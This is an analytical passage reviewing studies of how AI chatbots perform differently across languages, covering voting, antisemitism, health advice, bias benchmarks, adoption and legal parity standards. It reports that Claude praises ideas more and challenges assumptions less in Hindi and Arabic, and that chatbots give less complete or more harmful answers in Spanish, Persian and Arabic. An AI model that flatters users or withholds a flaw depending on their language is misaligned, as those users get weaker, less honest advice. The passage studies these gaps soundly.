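Language can also affect the tone of advice. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers 309,815 real conversations in which users asked for something subjective. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A model labelled each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then reduced these to four scales based on which values tended to appear together.

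Claude's responses differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may form different impressions of how good it is.

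The conversations were not translations of one another. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, but users may also differ in ways that these labels don't capture. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule it out. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, so they are of little use for describing any single conversation.

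A smaller experiment found more agreement between languages. A writer for The Argument had people translate a set of questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked three chatbots each question three times in each language. The answers reflected much the same liberal values in every language. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because a model's answers can take the same position in every language and still be worded more gently in Hindi.

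### When a difference is a fault

Anthropic does not know how much of the variation is desirable. One view is that everyone who asks the same question should get the same substance. Someone about to invest their savings needs to hear about a flaw in their plan, whatever language they use. If Claude corrects details and asks for evidence less often in Hindi, its Hindi users get worse service, even if the conversation is pleasant.

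The opposite view is that a good reply follows the conventions of its language, and that uniform replies would impose those of English. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, argues that making replies in every language as rigorous as those in English would be a bias of its own, arguably a worse one. Similarly, Pourdavood (2026) argues in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that because particular people wrote the principles that guide Claude, a model that follows them equally in all languages may spread one culture's outlook. *MENLO* gives higher grades to replies that use local expressions and respect local manners.

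These views conflict less if we separate what a reply tells the user from how it says it. A Hindi reply that praises the plan before naming the same flaw has changed its manner, but one that omits the flaw leaves the user with less information. The distinction isn't always clear, since a user may not recognize a very polite warning as a warning. Hindi speakers could settle many such cases by reading the reply and saying what they would do next. hilaryan also warns that an apparent convention may only reflect which texts happened to be in the training data, and that only people who know the language can tell.

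The answers about China are harder to defend as adaptation to a language's conventions, because whether a country has competitive elections or a government-controlled press doesn't depend on the language of the question. However, the study measured which answer was more favourable, not which was more accurate. English sources are slanted too, so the English answer isn't necessarily right.

### Do low bias scores mean fairer models?

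Tests of social bias seem to show that models are fairer in other languages than in English. Kumar (2026) examined this in *Lost in Translation*, using ten open-weight models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each of the 362 English test items has a short context and two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Google Translate was used to translate the items into seven other languages.

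The score is based on the probability the model assigns to each continuation, averaged over its tokens. If the averages are 0.30 for the stereotyped version and 0.26 for the other, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.26), or 0.536. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The table gives the results for five of the languages, averaged over the ten models.

| | Average score | Items where the model prefers the stereotype | Same choice as in English |
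|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 63% |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 56% |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 57% |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 54% |

Every model scored highest in English. To find out how much of the gap was noise, Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by machine-translating them into another language and back. This typically moved a model's average by only 0.008. The gaps for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, but the Spanish gap was not.

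A low score could mean that the model doesn't understand the language, since a model that understood nothing would have no preference between the two continuations and score a perfect 0.5. The models did find it harder in the other languages, especially Hindi and Swahili, to tell the two continuations from an unrelated sentence. But the drop in scores stayed about the same when Kumar kept only items on which they did this well.

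The preferences in the other languages were also about as strong as in English, but often in the opposite direction. Averaging hides this, because two items with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 average 0.5, the same as two items on which the model has no preference. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording but only 0.23 with its score after translation. In Hindi and Spanish, scores barely changed when another model reworded the translated items, so these scores were not just random.

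Bad translation explains little of the drop. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 69% of the translations fully preserved the contrast between the two continuations. For these, the drop beyond the effect of rewording was 0.018, compared with 0.020 for the whole set. No native speaker reviewed the translations, so subtler changes of meaning may remain.

The models therefore lean less towards the stereotypes in the English tests, and their low scores are not evidence of simple incomprehension. The scores are not evidence of fairness either, because the models may reproduce other stereotypes that these tests don't cover. Bias tests written for one culture, such as KoBBQ for Korean and IndiBias for India, are a better way to look for those. Like local exams, they have no exact English counterpart, so they can show that a model is biased in Hindi but not whether it is more biased in Hindi than in English.

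## Audits of chatbots in use and reports of harm

A gap in scores between languages is a harm only if it affects somebody. A model may miss more exam questions in Yoruba than in English without harming anyone, but even a small gap can keep people from voting if it concerns a registration deadline. To look for such effects, researchers audit chatbots by asking questions that real users might ask and checking whether the replies tell them what they need to know. Other researchers study who uses chatbots and in which language.

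### Three kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) sorts the harms that software can cause into five types. Three of them can result directly from a performance gap between languages, and each requires different evidence to establish.

| Harm | Meaning | Invented example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-of-service harm | a system works worse for one group of users than for another | a Spanish speaker has to ask three times to get a full answer | equivalent requests in both languages, graded by the same standard |
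| Allocative harm | a group loses a benefit, information or an opportunity | a voter misses a deadline and cannot vote | what happened to people afterwards, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Representational harm | a system repeats demeaning beliefs about a group | a chatbot treats an ethnic slur as an ordinary word | the judgement of readers who know the language and the group |

A performance gap between two groups of users counts as a quality-of-service harm even if it causes no further harm. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) includes in this category the extra effort some people must make to get the same result. Audits easily miss this effort. For example, a Yoruba speaker who translates a question into English before asking it may get an excellent answer, and a record of the conversation would show no fault.

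### Comparing a chatbot with the alternative

Suppose a health chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 70% in Swahili. It helps Swahili speakers if they previously had only a search engine that led them to the right answer 60% of the time, but makes them worse off if a clinic uses it to replace a nurse who was right 85% of the time. The gap to English is 20 points in both cases, so it doesn't show whether Swahili speakers gain or lose from the chatbot, only that they get less accurate answers than English speakers do. They may object to that even if they gain.

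*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* reports that chatbots answer about 80% of yes-or-no health questions correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for search engines. A chatbot whose accuracy was ten percentage points lower in another language would still do at least as well as those search engines. But a search engine shows several pages that a careful reader can compare, while a chatbot usually gives one confident answer. If that answer is wrong and the reader believes it, they can be worse off than if they had no answer.

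### Voting questions in English and Spanish

In June 2026, about five months before the US midterm elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, tested six chatbots on voting in ten states. ISD asked each chatbot 20 questions per state, once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 replies (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Fifteen of the questions for each state were ordinary ones, such as whether people can vote by mail. The other five contained a false or misleading claim, for example about noncitizens voting. The chatbots could search the web.

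For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote full answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in each reply, and seven analysts graded the replies. They found 71% of the English replies accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The difference is 16 percentage points, not the 16 percent decline given in the audit's summary. The share of faulty replies was about one and a half times as high in Spanish (45%) as in English (29%).

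| Accurate and complete replies (%) | English | Spanish | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | under 64 | under 76% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 | 62% |

Scores on translated exams give little indication of such gaps. On Global-MMLU, Sonnet 4.6 scored only about two points lower on average in high-resource languages than in English, yet here it lost 14 points in Spanish, which has more text than almost any other language. Anthropic ran Global-MMLU at maximum effort and ISD used default settings, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ. A voter needs every deadline and exception that applies, and about 64% of the drop in Spanish came from incomplete or unclear replies. A multiple-choice exam can't detect omissions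 because the model only has to pick the right option.

The simplest question, whether people could vote by mail in a given state, produced one of the largest gaps. The models answered it completely 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Some incomplete replies omitted deadlines or didn't mention that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot. Others translated terms so literally that they confused polling places with county election offices. Outdated or plainly wrong replies were also more common in Spanish (18% against 12%). A recurring error was to say that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. De la Fuente and colleagues don't link this error to either language.

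Part of the gap may arise because the models search the web less often in Spanish. On ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten of the Spanish replies that cited no source were complete. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched in these cases. In discussing the misleading questions, they report that one in six Spanish replies had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English. If the same shares applied to the ordinary questions, about 65% of the Spanish replies with sources would have been complete, against some 72% in English, and the gap would be less than half as large. This is a rough estimate, because models may skip the search on different questions in each language. If it is right, developers could narrow the gap by making their models search as often in Spanish as in English, without improving the models' Spanish.

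The models rejected 91% of false claims in English and 89% in Spanish. Muse Spark rejected more in Spanish than in English (82% against 76%). De la Fuente and colleagues point out that journalists and fact-checkers have covered these claims extensively, so the result may not extend to new or local rumours. A language model graded these responses and analysts checked only 5% of its grades, so more lenient grading in one language could have hidden a small gap.

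The differences between models are less certain than the overall gap. ISD asked each question only once, and each model gave 150 ordinary replies per language. If those replies are treated as independent samples, the 7-point difference between GPT-5.5's two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. The 16-point gap across all six models is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers also chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where outdated answers are more likely. They reached five of the six models through programming interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps.

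The audit is good evidence of a quality-of-service harm to anyone who asks in Spanish. It doesn't show that anybody lost a vote, and surveys cited by ISD suggest that few American voters knowingly ask chatbots about politics. The people most at risk are those who can't switch to English. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly a third of California's eligible voters are Latino and that one in five of these speak only Spanish, or about 6% of the state's eligible voters. To find an allocative harm, researchers would have to compare rejected ballots and missed deadlines among Spanish-only voters who used chatbots with those among similar voters who used the election office's Spanish pages.

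### Antisemitism in English and Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran. For *How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism* (2026), it gave each model eight questions about the war, Iran and Jews, asking each question ten times in each language. That makes 640 replies, although the ADL reports 800.

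One question was whether recent US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini always identified the word as antisemitic in English but rarely did so in Persian, where it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. The Persian word is a common insult, and the ADL suggests that training data contains far more uses of it than explanations of what is wrong with it. A reply that passes over the insult treats it as a normal way to talk about politics, which is a representational harm even though a Persian speaker would already know that the word is derogatory.

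The Persian replies were also less informative. When asked about Americans dying in the war, Gemini named the war and mentioned casualties in its English reply, but its Persian reply described what US involvement might look like if a conflict broke out. ChatGPT's English replies contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian replies contained none. The ADL distinguishes such gaps in knowledge from differences in how readily a model names a prejudice. The knowledge gaps are easier to judge because, although customs about tone and the values that Claude's replies express differ between languages, Persian customs give no reason to omit a war.

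The evidence on wording is weaker. The ADL used Gemini to translate the Persian replies into English before analysing them, and a native speaker checked only 20. Translation can make a firm sentence sound hesitant, but it could not have removed 300 links. The ADL also gives no rates, so readers can't tell how often each model failed or compare the size of the gap with the one in Spanish. The headline of the ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), is too strong, because some of the Persian replies in the ADL's examples do call a phrase offensive or mention its antisemitic undertones.

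ISD found that the models rejected false claims about equally often in English and Spanish, which seems to conflict with the ADL's findings. There is much less text in Persian than in Spanish, which may explain the difference, but the two organisations also counted different things. In one Persian reply, Grok wrote that Donald Trump was not "in the strictest sense" a puppet of the Jews. ISD would probably have counted this as a rejection, because its grading scheme has no category for a half-hearted denial. An audit that records only whether a model rejects a claim can therefore miss differences between languages that would be clear to a reader.

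### Health advice

An early audit of health advice, *Better to Ask in English* by Jin and colleagues, compared answers in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi and found the English ones best. Later audits mostly agree, but the size of the gap varies. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, almost all the chatbots gave better answers about drug doses for older patients with different levels of kidney function in English than in German. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* found a small but statistically significant advantage for English over Arabic and Chinese on questions about dental emergencies.

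*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* shows why an average can mislead. Muslims with diabetes who fast during Ramadan may need to change the timing and dose of their medicine. The researchers compared 276 replies from three chatbots with international guidelines. About 77% of the replies in both languages agreed fully with the guidelines, and language had no statistically significant effect. Yet replies that were harmful or contradicted the guidelines were more common in Arabic.

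| Harmful or contradictory replies | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (46 per language) | 7 | 5 |
| Copilot (46 per language) | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini (46 per language) | 2 | 8 |
| All three (138 per language) | 11 (8.0%) | 19 (13.8%) |

Arabic had more harmful replies but fewer partly correct ones, so the share of good replies was the same in both languages. The difference of 5.8 points in harmful replies could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 13. But the audit has too few replies to show parity either. It can't rule out 13 more harmful replies per hundred in Arabic, which would matter a great deal to patients. ChatGPT did slightly better in Arabic than in English, so the gap may also depend on the chatbot.

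The kind of mistake can also differ between languages. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, the typical safety problem in English was a reference to services that didn't fit the local health system, while in Chinese it was a recommendation to add unproven therapies to the patient's treatment. Two languages could therefore have the same number of errors but different risks, since an unproven therapy might interact with a patient's medicine, while a reference to the wrong service might only lead to a wasted phone call.

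Uneven training text may be one cause. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* describes one large public collection, MMedC, which is 41% English and covers only six languages, not including German or Arabic.

The researchers who studied drug doses suggest asking in English or translating the question first, but they say the effect of translation on the quality of the answer still needs testing. A German doctor who reads English well can follow this advice with some extra work, but a patient who knows only Arabic cannot. A mistranslated dose could also be more dangerous than a vague reply.

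### Adoption where low-resource languages dominate

People who find that a chatbot works badly in their language may stop using it, and then audits of its replies will not include them. Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft looked for this effect in usage data from 147 countries and territories. In 2025, an average of 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. The first group of countries is also poorer and has less access to electricity and the internet, which explains most of the difference.

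To separate these influences, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource language countries in income, electricity, internet access and age. After this adjustment, an adoption gap of 2.1 percentage points remained. They estimate that adoption would have been about 12% instead of 10% without the language disadvantage, a relative increase of 21% (95% interval 4% to 38%). Three other methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and for two of them the interval just included zero. Few countries with better-resourced languages are otherwise similar, so the weighted comparison group provides only as much information as about 21 countries would.

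The classification of countries adds further uncertainty. Misra and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract one dominant language for each country from a reference work. French is the official language of both Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, but they classified Benin as a high-resource country and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource one. They report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps.

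They conclude that language is an independent barrier to adoption. The data fit this conclusion, but the analysis leaves out literacy, digital skills, the higher token costs of some languages and any measure of how well models perform in each language. People in Malawi or Laos, which Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names as examples, may use chatbots less because the models perform poorly in Chichewa and Lao, or because fewer websites and apps in these languages lead people to a chatbot.

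Changes over time could help settle this, since models have improved more in some languages than in others. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links rapid growth in AI use in Asia partly to better language support. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese. The share of people using AI in Japan then rose by 3.4 points in early 2026. But it also rose by 3.3 points in the United Kingdom and 3.8 in Ireland, where better Japanese can't have been the reason. Japan started from a lower level, so its relative growth was about twice as fast, which gives some support to Microsoft's explanation. New image tools and government policies may also have contributed.

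The share of people using AI in Laos grew by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, one of the fastest rates in the world. Growth from a low base can be fast even as the absolute gap widens. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures, gives second-quarter shares of 28.8% and 16.2%, which widened the gap from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points.

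### People who switch to English

Some people use chatbots in a language other than their own. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations between 54,841 regular users and Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was larger than the estimated share of people who know English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller.

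They then compared how often each language was used with the average score of 15 models in that language on a translated knowledge test. Most languages with scores below about 65% appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. African languages, which averaged 41.3% on the test, were almost absent.

If people gave up on languages that the chatbot handled badly, we would expect this pattern, and many users would be doing extra work to get a useful reply. Daepp and Slaughter don't claim to have shown this, and their data suggest another reason. Schoolwork was the most common use in two thirds of countries and was especially common in poorer ones. Many African schools teach in English or French, so pupils may use English because their homework is in English. Early users were probably also more educated than their neighbours and more likely to know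 English.

If models improve in Hausa and Hausa speakers still write in English, schooling or habit is a more likely explanation than poor performance. Repeating the study with data from late 2026 would be a fairly direct test, since the best models' scores in African languages have risen so much since 2024. However, safeguards against harmful replies have proved weaker in some languages, and Daepp and Slaughter warn that speakers of these languages could suffer more of the harm as access spreads.

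### Translation in asylum cases and public services

Machine translation can do more direct harm when an official bases a decision on the translation. Suppose an asylum seeker writes in Pashto that soldiers came to her house in spring, and a program translates this as autumn. When she says "spring" at her interview, the officer may think she is lying and refuse her claim. The refusal would be a serious allocative harm, even if the program translated 99% of her statement correctly.

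An asylum file that contains the original statement, the translation and the reasons for refusal can show that a translation error harmed one person, but not how often this happens. Refusal rates by language don't show this either, because speakers of different languages come from different countries and have different reasons for seeking asylum. A better method would be to take a random sample of decided cases, have qualified translators retranslate the statements, and count the errors that bear on the decision.

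Applying the same check to cases that human interpreters handled would allow a comparison between the program and the interpreters. Interpreters also make mistakes, and for some languages an office may have to wait months for one. A program that makes more errors than an interpreter could still be useful for arranging an appointment, where a person can easily correct a mistake, but unacceptable for recording testimony.

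### Machine-written text in small Wikipedias

A different kind of harm can build up in the texts models learn from. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more Wikipedia articles than German, mainly because a Swedish programmer's bot wrote most of the Cebuano ones from databases. Joshi and colleagues, whose resource classes rely partly on Wikipedia page counts, placed Cebuano in class 3, alongside Indonesian. The article count made Cebuano look much better supplied with text than its speakers' own writing would have.

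That bot used fixed templates, but translation programs and chatbots can now fill a small Wikipedia with fluent-looking articles on any subject, and a few volunteers may be unable to check them all. If the articles contain invented words or wrong grammar, developers who train on Wikipedia will pass these faults on to the next model. People who use that model to write more articles will add to the problem.

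This could also distort the measured gap. Singh and colleagues suspected that this had happened with Yoruba. A model trained on more machine-translated text might score higher on machine-translated tests without getting better at understanding what Yoruba speakers write. Counting suspicious articles can't prove that this has happened in a commercial model whose training text is secret. Researchers could train two small models on the same language, one with the machine-written articles and one without, and test both on text by native speakers.

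### What institutions ask for

The auditors want equal treatment across languages but don't define it with a number. De la Fuente and colleagues ask developers to make closing the language gap a separate goal and to check that replies in other languages are as complete as English ones. The ADL wants models to be as accurate and well sourced in Persian as in English. The Hong Kong researchers conclude that testing a chatbot in one language is not enough for a health system that serves patients in several.

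Existing laws are more specific about whether people can get service in their language than about the quality of that service. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone may write to an EU institution in any of the Union's 24 official languages and must receive a reply in the same language. Someone who writes in Maltese must get a reply in Maltese, but the Charter sets no test of whether it is as complete as an English reply would have been. Private companies have no such obligation under the Charter.

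Under the US Voting Rights Act, a county must provide election materials in a minority language if, among other conditions, more than 10,000 or more than 5% of its voting-age citizens belong to that language group and have limited English. These thresholds determine who gets a translation, and the Act doesn't apply to what a private chatbot tells a voter. A 2024 US health rule required a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts. Such a review addresses the risk of a mistranslated dose but doesn't measure the performance gap between languages.

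The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including some that help officials examine asylum applications, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level. It sets no maximum difference in accuracy between languages. So none of these laws contains a measurable standard of parity.

ISD's results show that the form of such a standard would affect which models pass. If a rule allowed a gap of at most five points between English and Spanish, GPT-5.5 would fail, although its Spanish replies were complete and accurate more often than the English replies of four other models. A company could also meet that rule by making its English replies worse. Under a minimum standard of the kind that Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest, set at 80% accurate and complete replies in every language offered, GPT-5.5 would be the only one of the six models to pass.
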